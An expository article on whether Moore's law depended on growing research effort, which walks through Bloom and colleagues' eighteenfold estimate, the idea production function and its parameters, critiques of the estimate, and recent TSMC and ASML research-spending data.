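# How Much of Moore's Law Is Owed to Growing Research Effort

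## What Moore's law and research effort mean

Moore's law is the observation that the number of transistors on a computer chip doubles about every two years. A transistor is a tiny electrical switch, and a chip, or integrated circuit, is a piece of silicon that carries many of them wired together. The doubling continued for roughly half a century from the early 1970s and accounts for much of the fall in the price of computing. It came from the work of engineers at Intel, Texas Instruments, Samsung and dozens of other firms, not from a law of nature, and many of those engineers treated the next doubling as a target.

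*Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* (Bloom, Jones and colleagues, 2017) compares that record with the research effort behind it. From 1971 on, chip density grew at a steady rate of around 35% a year, while research effort rose eighteenfold. The growth rate stayed the same, though it should have risen sharply if more research simply meant faster progress. Perhaps the added researchers made little difference, since the industry had managed the same growth rate without them in 1971. Or perhaps each doubling was harder than the one before, and only a growing research effort kept the rate from falling. Both explanations fit the data, but they imply different growth rates once research effort stops growing. That difference matters to anyone who extends the past trend in computing power into the future, as many AI forecasts do.

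### What Moore counted

Moore's law is named after Gordon Moore, who directed research and development at Fairchild Semiconductor and later co-founded Intel. *Cramming More Components onto Integrated Circuits* (Moore, 1965) discusses the cost per component. Adding components to a simple circuit lowers this cost, because more of them share the same piece of silicon and the same package. Past some point, however, so many circuits turn out defective that the cost per component rises again. The number of components per circuit that minimized this cost was about 50 in 1965. Moore expected it to reach about 1,000 by 1970, with each component costing a tenth as much.

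The number of components per chip that minimized the cost per component had been doubling roughly every year. The evidence for this was thin. According to the Computer History Museum's *1965* entry on the law, Moore drew his line through five points from 1959 to 1964. He extended it to 1975 and arrived at 65,000 components. He also checked that they would fit: the tolerances of the day already allowed a quarter of a million components per square inch, so 65,000 needed only a quarter of a square inch. He thought that reducing defects called for no fundamental research and that "only the engineering effort is needed."

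Ten years later Moore (1975), in *Progress In Digital Integrated Electronics*, took the growth apart. Annual doubling since 1959 implied a rise of about 65,000-fold. Larger chips accounted for a factor of about 20, and finer lines and spacings for a factor of about 32. Multiplied together these make 640, which left a factor of about 100 for what he called "circuit and device cleverness", meaning designs that wasted less of the surface on isolation and wiring. This had been the largest contribution of all, and it was nearly used up. Moore thought it might yield another factor of four. He therefore expected the pace to slow to a doubling every two years by the end of the decade. The two-year figure that became famous began as the forecast of a slowdown, and Moore's reason for it was that one source of improvement was running out. (The eighteen months that people often quote come from his Intel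 colleague David House, who was talking about chip performance.)

A two-year doubling corresponds to a continuous growth rate of 34.7% a year. A quantity that grows at a continuous rate g multiplies by e^(g × t) over t years. Doubling in two years means that e^(2g) = 2, so g = ln 2 / 2 = 0.347. The same growth produces a 41% rise from one January to the next, because it compounds during the year. Economists prefer the continuous rate because it makes the algebra below simple, and Bloom and colleagues round it to 35%. A quantity that doubles every two years from 1971 to 2014 doubles 21.5 times, which multiplies it by about three million.

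People use "Moore's law" to describe growth in at least four quantities. Transistor count is the number of transistors on a chip, and density is the number per unit of area. If, as Moore's figures for 1959 to 1975 indicate, the count rose 65,000-fold while chips grew 20 times larger, then the count doubled every twelve months but density rose only about 3,200-fold, doubling about every sixteen months. Price-performance is the number of computing operations that a dollar of hardware buys. It can improve with no change in the transistor count, when manufacturing gets cheaper or a better design does more with the same transistors. Energy efficiency is the amount of computing per unit of electricity. For decades it improved almost automatically with density, because a smaller transistor used proportionately less power. This relation, known as Dennard scaling after Robert Dennard of IBM, broke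 down in the mid-2000s.

Bloom and colleagues chose transistor count as the original and best-known version of the law, but acknowledge that they could have used performance per watt or the cost of computing. They use "count" and "density" more or less interchangeably. Moore's first version also included cost, though, since he counted components at the point of lowest cost.

### What counts as research effort

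Bloom and colleagues measure the input to research by dividing spending on research and development (R&D) by the going wage of skilled workers. They call the result the effective number of researchers, or research effort. They divide by the wage because wages rise over time, so a team of fixed size costs more every decade. A firm that spends $1 billion on R&D when a skilled worker earns $100,000 has 10,000 effective researchers, even if it employs 4,000 people and spends the rest on machines and materials.

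Dividing R&D spending by the wage partly adjusts for differences in talent. If firms hire the best people first, later hires earn less and so add less to measured research effort. Dividing by the wage also avoids mistaking economic growth for a decline in research productivity. In a growing economy, the ratio of progress to raw R&D dollars would fall even if a fixed number of people could keep a technology growing at a constant rate forever.

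Research productivity is the growth rate of the technology divided by research effort. When growth is steady and effort rises eighteenfold, research productivity by definition falls by a factor of eighteen, so the fall is not additional evidence.

In this literature, an "idea" is a proportional improvement, so going from 1,000 transistors to 1,010 counts the same as going from a billion to 1.01 billion. The percentage improvement that each researcher could deliver fell, even as the number of transistors each one added rose. Between 1971 and 2014, the number of transistors added to a chip each year grew about three million times, and the number added per effective researcher grew by a factor of more than 160,000. Bloom and colleagues grant that "Is exponential growth getting harder to achieve?" would in some ways have been a more accurate title for their paper.

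### The idea production function

To say what effort does, economists write down an idea production function, an equation that links the speed of progress to research effort and to the level the technology has already reached:

growth rate of A = α × S^λ × A^(−β)

A is the level of the technology, here the number of transistors on a chip. Its growth rate is the yearly change in A divided by A, which is 0.347 under Moore's law. S is research effort, measured in effective researchers. The constant α (alpha) scales the expression and makes the units match.

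The exponent λ (lambda) determines how much growth rises when more people do research at the same time. Doubling the number of researchers doubles the current growth rate if λ = 1, but raises it by only 41% if λ = 0.5. A value below 1 reflects teams duplicating each other's work, which economists call "stepping on toes". Bloom and colleagues use λ = 1 in their main calculations and try 3/4 as a check. They argue that the wage adjustment already accounts for the fall in average talent as research expands, and that an expansion spread over decades should cause less duplication than a sudden one. They acknowledge that there is no consensus on the right value. It could even exceed 1 if researchers help one another enough.

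The exponent β (beta) measures how fast progress gets harder as A rises. Jones (2021), in *The Past and Future of Economic Growth*, puts it at about 0.2 for Moore's law. At that value, each doubling of the transistor count cuts the growth rate that a given team can produce by 13%, so after ten doublings the same team manages only a quarter of its original growth rate. For the American economy as a whole, Jones finds a β of about 3 when λ is 1, which means that one doubling of productivity cuts the growth from a given effort to an eighth. By this measure, progress got harder much more slowly in chips than in the economy as a whole. Research effort on chips still had to multiply because the industry wanted to double the transistor count every two years.

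### Constant effort or growing effort

If β is 0, A drops out of the right-hand side and growth depends on S alone, so a constant number of researchers produces constant exponential growth for ever. Paul Romer built this case into his influential growth model of 1990. In that model every researcher can draw on all earlier designs, so an engineer today is more productive than an equally educated one a century ago, in exact proportion to the designs added since. Romer wrote that unbounded growth was "more like an assumption than a result of the model", and that whether research opportunities were running out was an empirical question. He saw no evidence in recent history that they were.

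If β = 0 and λ = 1, an eighteenfold increase in research effort should have raised the growth rate of transistor counts eighteenfold, so that they doubled about every 40 days. Even with λ = 0.5, which represents strong duplication of effort, they should have ended up doubling about every six months. A β of 0 fits the observed growth only if λ is also about 0, which would mean that research effort has no effect on the growth rate.

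That would mean the added researchers made little difference, and a steady trend cannot rule it out. In *Estimating Idea Production*, a survey of methods published by the research group Epoch AI, Erdil, Besiroglu and Ho (2024) treat rejecting λ = 0 as the minimum requirement for any measure of research input. They report that many measures fail this test in practice.

Jones (1995), in *R&D-Based Models of Economic Growth*, had already argued against constant returns for whole economies. Models in Romer's style predicted that more research would mean faster growth, but data from industrialised countries did not support this. Jones changed the model so that long-run growth depended on how fast the population grew, and with it the supply of researchers.

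Defenders of the older view replied that a bigger economy makes more kinds of products, so the extra researchers may be spread over more of them, with the number working on each product and that product's rate of improvement staying the same. National totals cannot show whether this is true. A single technology with its own record of progress and research budget is a better test, so Bloom and colleagues studied Moore's law and cases such as crop yields.

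When β is above 0, steady growth requires growing effort, and the equation shows how much. Take logarithms of both sides:

ln(growth rate of A) = ln α + λ × ln S − β × ln A

On a steady path, A and S each grow at a constant rate; call the rates g_A and g_S. The left-hand side is then constant, so the changes on the right must cancel, and λ × g_S = β × g_A. Rearranged:

g_A = (λ/β) × g_S

The ratio λ/β is the return to research, r. On a steady path, the technology doubles r times each time research effort doubles.

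If λ = 1 and β = 0.2, then r = 5, and research effort growing by 7% a year sustains 35% annual growth in transistor counts, close to Moore's law. If effort were then frozen at its current level, progress would continue but slow down, because every gain makes the next one harder. The change would be barely noticeable in the first year, but after about fourteen years the growth rate would have halved, so that a doubling would take four years. Solving the equation for constant effort gives A = (1 + 0.07t)^5, with A set to 1 at the start and t in years. A grows without limit, but it eventually falls behind any exponential.

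A one-off increase in research effort speeds up progress only temporarily in this example. If the number of researchers doubled overnight and then kept growing by 7% a year, progress would jump from 35% to 70% a year, fall to about 47% after ten years and drift back towards 35%. Chips would still end up with 2^5, or 32, times as many transistors as they would have had without the doubling. With β = 0, the same doubling would have raised the growth rate permanently.

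The quickest way to estimate r is to divide one growth rate by the other, which Erdil and colleagues call the naive method. It is exact only on a steady path, and even there it gives only the ratio of λ to β. A λ of 0.5 with a β of 0.1 also makes r = 5 and fits the same steady history, but if effort were frozen, the growth rate would take about 29 years to halve instead of fourteen. The history of Moore's law is more or less a long stretch of smooth growth in both quantities, so it is poor evidence for telling these cases apart.

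### Three questions inside one

"Did researchers drive Moore's law?" can mean at least three things, and the answers need not agree.

The question can mean whether chips would have improved with no researchers at all. Under the idea production function they would not have, since S = 0 makes growth zero for any positive λ, but that result is built into the equation by assumption. Factories may also learn by producing, and other fields supply materials and discoveries, but the equation has no separate term for these contributions. Bloom and colleagues point out that a discovery in materials science that improved chips would show up as higher productivity of semiconductor research. Few people doubt that somebody had to design the chips, so it adds little to say that Moore's law depended on research in this sense. That still leaves open whether the industry needed eighteen times as many effective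 researchers as it started with. In Romer's case, researchers are responsible for every advance, and a constant number of them is enough to sustain growth.

The question can also be whether exponential growth could last forever without growth in research effort. It could if β were exactly 0, but any positive value, however small, rules it out. This version of the question matters most to growth theory, but it may matter little in practice. With β at 0.01 and constant research effort, the growth rate would take nearly 300 years to halve. The equation also doesn't account for physical limits, such as the size of an atom, because it sets no upper limit on A.

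The remaining sense is how much less chips would have improved if the number of researchers had stayed at its 1971 level. It concerns only the added researchers, and the answer is a quantity. Forecasters need this version because the industry is unlikely to dismiss its engineers, but growth in its research effort must eventually slow. That effort grows by 7% a year, faster than the population the industry hires from, which is possible only by drawing people and money away from other work. The improvement lost when growth slows depends on the separate values of λ and β as well as on their ratio.

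## The accounting evidence: research effort rose eighteenfold from 1971 to 2014

The naive method of calculating r, the return to research, requires growth rates for the technology and for research effort. Moore's law gives the first. Bloom and colleagues estimated the second from company accounts and patent records, and their answer changed a great deal between drafts. The version they published in the *American Economic Review* in 2020 kept the 2017 working paper's headline figure of an eighteenfold rise.

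### From company accounts to effective researchers

The evidence comes from the R&D spending that companies report. It covers 30 semiconductor firms from around the world, including Intel, Fairchild, National Semiconductor, Motorola, Texas Instruments and Samsung, and 11 makers of chipmaking equipment. Most of the figures come from Compustat, a database of the accounts of listed companies. For a few firms, such as Siemens and Samsung, *Online Appendix to “Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?”* (Bloom, Jones and colleagues, 2019) adds figures from annual reports.

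Some companies, such as IBM and Toshiba, made much besides chips, and their accounts do not show how much of their R&D spending went to semiconductors. Bloom and colleagues therefore estimated the semiconductor share from the fraction of each firm's patents in class H01L, which covers semiconductor devices. If 20% of a firm's patents fall in H01L and the firm spends $1 billion on R&D, $200 million counts as semiconductor research. They smoothed the shares over several years so that one unusual year would not distort the total.

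They applied these weights in two ways. The broad measure includes all the R&D of specialised chip firms and uses patent shares only for conglomerates such as IBM, RCA, Texas Instruments, Toshiba and Samsung. The narrow measure uses patent shares for every firm. The choice matters most for Intel, whose share of patents in H01L fell from 75% in 1970 to 8% in 2010. Intel still made most of its money from processors in 2010, and patents on processor architecture fall into other classes, so 8% is probably too low for its chip research as a whole. But those patents have little to do with fitting more transistors on a chip, so the narrow measure may be closer to the research behind Moore's law. The baseline figure of 18 evidently comes from the broad measure.

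Finally, Bloom and colleagues divide research spending by the wage, measured as the average income of American men with at least four years of college. A fixed population that spends a fixed share of its income on chip research then counts as a constant number of effective researchers, however much incomes grow. This makes effective researchers the right quantity for testing Romer's model.

The wage still works as a deflator when laboratories buy machines as well as hiring people. Bloom and colleagues show this with a model in which research uses ordinary goods, and spending of R dollars adds α × R to the technology level each year. Dividing by A, and then multiplying and dividing by the wage w, gives:

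growth rate of A = (α × w/A) × (R/w)

If wages rise in step with technology, w/A is constant and growth depends only on R/w, the number of effective researchers. But the model describes a whole economy, and chips improved far faster than wages, so w/A was not constant for them. For chips, the case for dividing research spending by the wage depends mainly on the simpler argument about a fixed population.

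### Progress held at 35% a year

Bloom and colleagues assumed that transistor counts grew by 35% every year from 1971 to 2014, rather than measuring each year's growth. They did so because the historical record is close to a straight line on a logarithmic scale. They argue that any slowdown in Moore's law would strengthen their finding, since the same research would then have produced less.

That is correct for the overall decline in research productivity, but assuming a constant growth rate hides any changes within the period. The Soft Machines blog post *Eroom's law strikes again* plots the same R&D data adjusted for inflation, and shows spending levelling off around 2000 and rising again from 2010. If λ is 1 and β is 0.2, ten years of flat effort should have cut the growth rate from 35% to about 21%, but a series fixed at 35% cannot show whether this happened.

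Soft Machines also objects that users care about computing power, not transistors. Processor performance grew by 52% a year from 1984 to 2003, then by 23%, and by only 9% from 2011 to 2014. On this measure, the R&D needed for each doubling rose by about 18% a year. The post admits that the calculation is crude because it uses unsmoothed yearly figures, but it supports the view that a better measure of output would show a steeper fall in research productivity.

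### A steep fall with a small β

An eighteenfold rise over 43 years is growth of just under 7% a year. Research productivity fell at the same rate, which Bloom and colleagues put at 6.8%, and so halved about every ten years. With λ set to 1, the β of 0.2 comes from dividing 7 by 35.

Most of their other estimates are far higher, and not only the one for the American economy. For corn, soybeans and wheat they find values between 3.7 and 7.2, and for firms, judged by sales, market value or employment, values around 1 to 2. (Cotton is an exception. When they count research on pests and weeds as well as on seeds, its research productivity rises, and β comes out at −0.9.)

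The fall in research productivity over time depends on both β and how far the technology has moved. Progress got harder more slowly in chips than in the other fields, but chips went through so many doublings that even a small loss at each one added up to a large fall. Corn yields less than doubled between 1969 and 2009, yet research productivity for corn fell by a factor of about 50 on the measure that counts only seed research. Bloom and colleagues suggest that the chip industry was willing to pay for so much progress because computing is useful in almost every other industry, so demand for better chips kept growing.

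The comparison between fields also depends on what A measures. If A were the number of transistors along one side of a chip of fixed size, instead of the number on the whole chip, it would grow at half the rate, and the same research history would give a β of 0.4 and an r of 2.5 instead of 5. Both values of r are valid, but each applies only to its own measure, so an r calculated for transistor counts should not be used unchanged to forecast price-performance.

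### How far the estimate moves

Bloom and colleagues repeated the calculation with different firms, wages and assumptions. The first two columns of numbers in the table are theirs, except for the factors of 12 and 11, which are calculated from their yearly rates. β and r come from dividing those rates by 35%, except in the last row, where β is their own rounded figure.

| Calculation | Rise in research effort | Yearly change in research productivity | β | r |
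|---|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 18 times | −6.8% | 0.19 | 5.1 |
| Narrow measure | 8 times | −4.8% | 0.14 | 7.3 |
| Narrow, conglomerates and newer firms at half weight | 11 times | −5.6% | 0.16 | 6.3 |
| Broad, conglomerates and newer firms at half weight | 26 times | −7.6% | 0.22 | 4.6 |
| Intel only, narrow | 347 times | −13.6% | 0.39 | 2.6 |
| Intel and AMD, narrow | 352 times | −13.6% | 0.39 | 2.6 |
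| Baseline with λ = 0.75 | 18 times | −5.1% | 0.15 | 5.1 |
| Skilled wage growing 1 point faster | about 12 times | −5.8% | 0.17 | 6.0 |
| GDP per person in place of the wage | about 11 times | −5.6% | 0.16 | 6.3 |
| Industry productivity in place of density, 1975–2011 | not comparable | −4.4% to −4.6% | 0.3 | about 3 |

Intel's figures alone are weak evidence about the industry, because Intel was three years old in 1971 and its 347-fold rise is mostly the result of a small company becoming a large one. Giving conglomerates half weight raises the total increase. They did a larger share of the research in the early years, so halving their contribution shrinks the 1971 total proportionally more than the 2014 total.

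Lowering λ to 0.75 reduces β but leaves r unchanged, so the check cannot show which λ is right. It shows only that research productivity falls even if researchers duplicate each other's work.

The two wage checks address a flaw in the deflator. As more people go to college, the average graduate may become less able, so the average graduate's wage would rise more slowly than the wage for a given level of ability. Dividing by it would overstate the growth in research effort. Bloom and colleagues tried adding one percentage point a year to wage growth and, separately, replacing the wage with GDP per person. With either change, effort still rises more than tenfold.

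The last row uses a different measure of technology, total factor productivity, which is the part of an industry's output growth that growth in its labour, machines and materials does not explain. Bloom and colleagues smoothed this series for American semiconductor manufacturing and compared it with R&D from five years earlier, to allow for the time between research and production. They calculated β with and without the research of equipment makers, which belong to a separate industry in the statistics. That research should count towards the chip industry's productivity only if chip makers get some of the benefit of new machines without paying for it. The β of about 0.3 in the table comes from the versions that use the two alternative wage deflators. Industry productivity grew much more slowly than transistor counts, so a similar fall in research productivity gives a higher β.

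Excluding the rows for single firms, r is between about 4.6 and 7.3 for transistor counts and about 3 for industry productivity. Its value depends at least as much on which output is measured as on which firms are included.

### From 75 times to 18 times

In January 2017, Bloom and colleagues circulated a draft reporting that doubling chip density took more than 75 times as many researchers as in the early 1970s. Their baseline estimate was 78 times, and their alternative estimates ranged from 25 to 1,382. By September, they had lowered the headline figure to 18.

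The difference arose mainly because the first count omitted older companies. The January baseline counted research by specialised chip firms, plus 50% of Texas Instruments' research and 21% of Motorola's. It left out AT&T, IBM, Toshiba, NEC, Hitachi, General Electric, RCA, Philips, Siemens and Samsung, among others, because Bloom and colleagues had not yet worked out how much of these companies' research concerned semiconductors. They warned in a note in the draft that leaving out firms like AT&T and IBM might exaggerate the growth of research. The patent weights allowed them to include these companies.

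Intel's share of the estimated 1971 total fell from 2.7% in the January draft to 0.4% in the September version. Intel's own 1971 spending had not changed, so the estimated total for that year must have grown about sevenfold between the two versions. Since the factor fell from 78 to 18, the 2014 estimate can have grown by only about half.

Adding the new firms changed the implied r much less than the headline growth factor, raising r from about 3.5 to about 5. Growth rates over 43 years are not very sensitive to the starting level, so cutting the factor by three quarters lowers the annual growth of effort only from 10.1% to 6.8%. The revision also shows that the most worrying error is research missing from the early years, which makes the growth in effort look larger. Bloom and colleagues acknowledge that this bias could remain. If the true 1971 total was twice their figure, effort rose ninefold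 and r is about 7. For effort not to have risen at all, they would have to have missed more than nine tenths of the chip research in 1971.

The series covers only companies, so it omits semiconductor research at universities and government laboratories. If they did a larger share of the work in 1971 than in 2014, total research effort grew by less than a factor of 18. Discoveries in other fields raise a similar problem. In a footnote to the January draft, Bloom and colleagues concede that if chip research benefited more from such discoveries at the start of the period than at the end, the calculation could understate what semiconductor R&D contributed. They knew of no evidence that chip research had benefited more at the start.

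### Which firms belong in the total

The blog Nintil suggests that the sample may instead include too many firms. Broadcom and Analog Devices design chips, but neither is known for increasing the number of transistors on a processor, so perhaps their R&D should not count. Intel has also been by far the largest spender in recent years, so if it had become unusually inefficient, the apparent fall in the industry's research productivity might reflect a decline at Intel alone.

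The published figures allow a rough test of the second point. According to the January draft, Intel's total R&D, divided by the wage, rose 1,265-fold. If the baseline counts all of Intel's research, Intel's share of the total grew from 0.4% in 1971 to a little over a quarter in 2014. The other firms together would still have increased their effort about thirteenfold, so Intel accounts for a large part of the rise but not most of it.

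Nintil ran a different test using only firms involved in chip manufacturing, namely TSMC, the Taiwanese company that makes chips designed by other firms, and the suppliers of factory equipment. Their combined R&D spending rose about fifteenfold from 1995 to 2015. The skilled wage nearly doubled over the same period, from $48,450 to $92,898, so the number of effective researchers rose 8.1-fold. Nintil compares this with the factor of 8 from the narrow measure and concludes that the result holds.

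However, an eightfold rise in 20 years is growth of more than 10% a year, while the narrow measure took 43 years to rise as much. Taken at face value, the test suggests that effort grew faster than the baseline. But TSMC was a young company in 1995, and its research budget grew partly because it took over manufacturing from other firms, so the comparison has the same weakness as the one with Intel alone. The comparison still makes constant effort look very unlikely for manufacturing. Nintil also points out that Bloom and colleagues apply American wages to firms in Taiwan and Europe, which undercounts researchers wherever engineers earn less than in the United States.

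### Four assumptions that would cancel the rise

Guzey, Rischel and colleagues make a broader attack in their 2021 essay *Issues with Bloom et al's "Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?"*. They object, among other things, that an idea might add a fixed number of transistors instead of a fixed percentage. In a reply printed in the essay, Bloom and colleagues say they study exponential growth because it underlies rising living standards. Guzey and colleagues concede that how an idea is defined doesn't affect whether a constant number of researchers can sustain exponential growth.

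Their other objection does bear on that question. They show how four assumptions, none of which they consider absurd, would turn the eighteenfold rise into a fall:

1. Use the narrow measure, which reduces the factor from 18 to 8.
2. Assume that only half of the remaining semiconductor research still concerns transistor density, because firms now also work on solar cells, sensors and other devices. The factor falls to 4.
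3. Assume that the typical researcher has become less talented and produces a quarter as many ideas, because the ablest people now go into software. The factor falls to 1.
4. Assume that older and more bureaucratic firms make each researcher half as productive. The factor falls to 0.5.

Only the first step uses measured data on chip research. The second is a reasonable guess, since patent class H01L covers devices unrelated to processors. The third alone accounts for a factor of four. To support it, Guzey and colleagues cite studies of mathematically gifted children, in which those in the top 0.25% later obtained patents about six times as often as those about three quarters of a percentile lower. They then assume, without offering any measurement, that the typical chip researcher fell from the 99.75th to the 99.25th percentile of ability.

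The wage adjustment corrects for lower talent only if less able researchers earn proportionately less. Guzey and colleagues doubt that they do. Steve Wozniak, who went on to co-found Apple, earned $25,000 a year as an engineer at Hewlett-Packard in 1976, only about 22% more than the average male graduate. If pay differs much less than ability, a firm that loses its best engineers can spend the same amount and get much less research. This is a weakness in the measure, but one salary is not enough to establish how large it is or whether it grew over time.

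The fourth step differs from the others because it assumes that firms waste more of their researchers' time. The number of researchers has still risen under this assumption, but there is another explanation of why each of them achieves less. The distinction may not matter much for the history of Moore's law, but it matters for a forecast, because a better-run firm could waste less of its researchers' time, while no reorganisation can bring back easy improvements that engineers have already made.

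Guzey and colleagues find it implausible that the number of researchers needed for each doubling stayed constant. Bloom and colleagues rest their reply on the same point, writing that their finding could be wrong only if the worldwide number of researchers of constant quality working on Moore's law was the same in 1975 and 2005. The objections cast more doubt on the size of the estimate. If one accepts only the first two steps, effort rose fourfold, or about 3% a year, β falls to 0.09 and r rises to about 11. With a smaller rise in effort and the same progress, each doubling of effort goes with more doublings of the transistor count, so critics who think the study exaggerates the growth in research are not arguing that research matters less.

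### Harder to find, or harder to use

Bloom and colleagues also raise the possibility that established firms have shifted towards defensive R&D, which protects their market position without improving the product. Research productivity would then fall even if improvements were as easy to find as before. They mention a theoretical model of this kind but do not estimate how much of the R&D in their data is defensive. For this shift to explain the entire fall in research productivity for chips, the useful share of R&D would have to have dropped from 100% in 1971 to about 6% in 2014. A smaller shift is possible, and it would have the same effect on the estimates as including firms that do not work on density.

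A more recent challenge comes from data on firms in general. In addition to their case studies, Bloom and colleagues had compared the R&D of American listed companies with the growth of each company's sales, market value or employment. In the 469 companies they could follow over three decades, research productivity measured by sales fell by an average factor of nine. But sales are an indirect measure of ideas, since a company may discover as much as before and still fail to turn its discoveries into growth.

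*Growth is Getting Harder to Find, Not Ideas* (Fort, Goldschlag and colleagues, 2026) examined the two steps separately. Using a new 45-year panel of patenting by all American firms, it found that the average number of patents per unit of R&D had risen, and that patenting showed no systematic decline after allowing for research inputs. The link between a firm's patent growth and its labour productivity growth also held fairly steady. The decline was in the part of growth that patents did not account for. Asterisk's *Ideas Aren't Getting Harder to Find* similarly suggests that ideas may have become harder to sell.

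In the economy as a whole, this matters for policy. EIG's *AI and the Real Bottlenecks to Growth* points out that if the constraint is a lower gain per researcher, the remedy is more or better researchers, possibly including AI systems, whereas a constraint elsewhere would need a different remedy.

The challenge is weaker for Moore's law. A transistor count measures what engineers built, whether or not the chip sold well, so difficulty in selling cannot explain why the same growth rate took more research. Patents per dollar can also rise while each patent covers a smaller technical step, although Fort and colleagues found a steady link between patents and productivity growth, which suggests that this was not the general pattern.

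Their findings do affect the patent weights that Bloom and colleagues used to separate chip research from other research. Patent shares approximate research shares only if a patent takes about the same R&D spending in every class. A general rise in patents per dollar leaves the shares unchanged. But if patents in other fields became cheaper relative to those in H01L, the weights understate recent semiconductor research, and effort grew by more than the narrow measure indicates.

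## Other ways to measure researchers and chip progress

The return to research is one growth rate divided by another, and each could be measured with other data. Headcounts could replace R&D spending divided by the wage, and a chip's speed, price or cost could replace its number of transistors. The studies that debate the eighteenfold rise all start from spending. None compares its figures with a worldwide count of chip researchers going back to 1971, so the evidence on headcounts comes from scattered company reports. There is much more evidence on output, and it changes r substantially.

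### Budgets and people

The Taipei Times (2020) reported that TSMC spent $2.96 billion on R&D in 2019 and had 6,534 people working on it. That is about $453,000 per person. Dividing the budget by a skilled American wage of roughly $100,000 gives about 30,000 effective researchers, more than four times the actual staff. Most of the spending above that wage presumably went on machines, test wafers and materials.

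Because r depends only on growth, a gap between the two measures affects it only if the gap changes over time. Suppose chip firms' R&D budgets were twice their researchers' pay in 1971 and four times that pay in 2014. The number of people doing research would then have risen ninefold, rather than eighteenfold as the effective researcher measure shows, and r would be about 7 instead of 5.

Some widening is likely, because some research inputs became much more expensive. Chipmakers print circuits through a set of masks, which work like stencils. A set cost $450,000 to $700,000 in 2001 and $10 million to $18 million for the generation that Intel introduced in 2014, according to *Measuring Moore's Law* (Flamm, 2020). Skilled wages less than doubled in the two decades to 2015, so a budget that only keeps pace with wages pays for fewer experiments than it used to. But costlier experiments are arguably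 one way progress gets harder, and a headcount would not include their cost.

Headcounts also give a new graduate the same weight as a veteran and ignore changes in working hours. They can even fall while spending rises. ASML, the Dutch company that makes the most advanced machines for printing chips, raised its R&D budget by 9.2% in 2025, to €4.7 billion, according to *Message from our CFO, Roger Dassen*. Yet IO+'s *ASML posts record profits but also wave of layoffs* describes plans to cut about 1,700 jobs, mostly in R&D management. If those managers were slowing the engineers down, as Guzey and colleagues suspect happens at older firms, useful effort could rise while the headcount falls.

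Total employment is a poor substitute for either measure. TSMC had 83,825 employees at the end of 2024, according to Longterm Wiki's *TSMC — Headcount*, and fewer than a sixth of them would be researchers even if its research staff had doubled since 2019. ASML's *2025 Annual Report* gives a workforce of more than 44,000, which also covers every kind of job. The large employment figures that industry bodies often quote include factory staff, whose numbers depend mainly on how many chips the world buys.

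Spending is also easier to trace back through time. American accounting rules require companies to disclose how much they spend on R&D, but not how many people do it. The US National Science Foundation surveys companies about their R&D staff, but national figures are a poor measure of an industry that has moved between countries. When research moves from Texas to Taiwan, an American count shows a decline even if the worldwide total is unchanged.

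Patents and papers carry names, so they offer another way to count people across borders. But TSMC protects much of its production know-how as trade secrets, so the engineers behind it may never appear as inventors. In 2025 the company filed 9,722 patent applications and registered 154,596 trade secrets, according to its sustainability report. Patenting also responds to bonuses and campaigns. Employees submitted 2,509 inventions to TSMC's annual patent campaign in 2025, more than twice as many as the year before, and their inventiveness is unlikely to have doubled in a year.

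A count of paper authors would include university researchers, whom company accounts leave out, but would miss many of the people who make a new process work in a factory. The papers that TSMC highlights in its annual report, for example, concern experimental memory cells and heat-conducting films, while the company does not publish the details of its newest production process.

### Research spending since 2014

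The series that Bloom and colleagues built ends in 2014. TSMC's R&D spending rose from $2.2 billion in 2016 to $7.9 billion in 2025, a continuous rate of 14% a year, reaching a new high every year. Skilled American wages rose by a little over 3% a year between 1995 and 2015. If wages kept rising at that rate, TSMC's effective researchers increased by about 11% a year, well above the baseline of 6.8% for the whole industry.

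This does not show that the industry's research effort sped up. TSMC's sales quadrupled over the same nine years, and the company takes sales into account when setting its R&D budget. In 2020 it expected to spend 8.5% of revenue on R&D until 2030, but by 2025 the share had fallen to 6.5% because revenue grew faster than research spending. Meanwhile, GlobalFoundries, another contract manufacturer, stopped developing its next generation of chips in 2018. By Flamm's count, that left only Samsung, Intel and TSMC at the leading edge of processor manufacturing. Part of TSMC's R&D growth therefore replaced research that other companies used to do.

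Even the latest yearly growth figures depend on the currency. TSMC's 2025 spending rose by 25% in US dollars but by 21% in Taiwanese dollars. According to TSMC's accounts, the company spent NT$42.9 billion in January and February 2026, an annual pace about 4% above 2025, but two months is too short a period to establish a slowdown.

TSMC's total also includes research that has little to do with packing more transistors onto a chip. This research includes work on display drivers, image sensors and power chips for electric vehicles, as well as efforts to raise the yield of existing processes. Higher yields lower the cost of a transistor without making it smaller, so spending on yield belongs in a calculation of price but perhaps not of density.

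Other research does not appear in chipmakers' accounts. TSMC works with the Belgian research centre IMEC, the American Semiconductor Research Corporation and universities. ASML, whose R&D budget is more than half the size of TSMC's, has about 5,100 suppliers of its own. Bloom and colleagues included equipment makers, but not the suppliers further up the chain or the firms that write chip-design software. Design has become a larger part of the work. According to a Gartner study that Flamm cites, designing an advanced chip cost under $30 million in 2004 and $270 million in 2014. If the missing research grew faster than the research in the accounts, effort rose more than the baseline indicates.

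A worldwide total of research effort should include researchers at Chinese chip companies, but they add to effort without advancing the frontier much, so counting them lowers the measured r. These companies now make their own high-bandwidth memory and AI processors, though both still trail the best foreign products, as Del Sozzo, Fleming and colleagues report in *How Much Progress Has There Been in NVIDIA Datacenter GPUs?* (2026). The companies' research repeats much of what foreign firms already know, partly because American export controls keep those firms from sharing it.

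### The cost of a transistor

On the output side, transistor counts say nothing about cost. Flamm splits the cost into two factors:

cost per transistor = processing cost per area of silicon × area per transistor

A new generation of manufacturing technology traditionally shrank the smallest feature on a chip by 30%. Since 0.7 × 0.7 is about 0.5, each transistor took up about half the area. The cost of processing a given area stayed nearly constant over long periods because chipmakers moved to larger wafers, the discs of silicon on which they make many chips at once. If a new generation arrives every three years, the cost per transistor falls by 21% a year. From the mid-1990s, generations arrived every two years, which implies a fall of almost 30% a year.

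Both factors later worsened. The last move to larger wafers came around 2002, and the next, which Intel had expected in 2012, never happened. Shrinking also slowed. In TSMC's published comparison, the area of a chip with the same functions roughly halved at each step from the 55-nanometre to the 7-nanometre generation, but fell by only 26% at each of the next two steps. TSMC began producing 7-nanometre chips in volume in 2018 and 3-nanometre chips in 2022, so density grew by about 15% a year over that period, less than half the historical rate of Moore's law.

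A single company can publish conflicting figures for the same years. In 2012 Intel told investors that its cost per transistor had fallen by 89% since 2004. In 2015 it gave the fall between the same two chip generations as only 74%. Flamm thinks Intel probably changed its definition of transistor area, from the area that transistors occupy on real chips to a theoretical area that leaves out some of the space for wiring.

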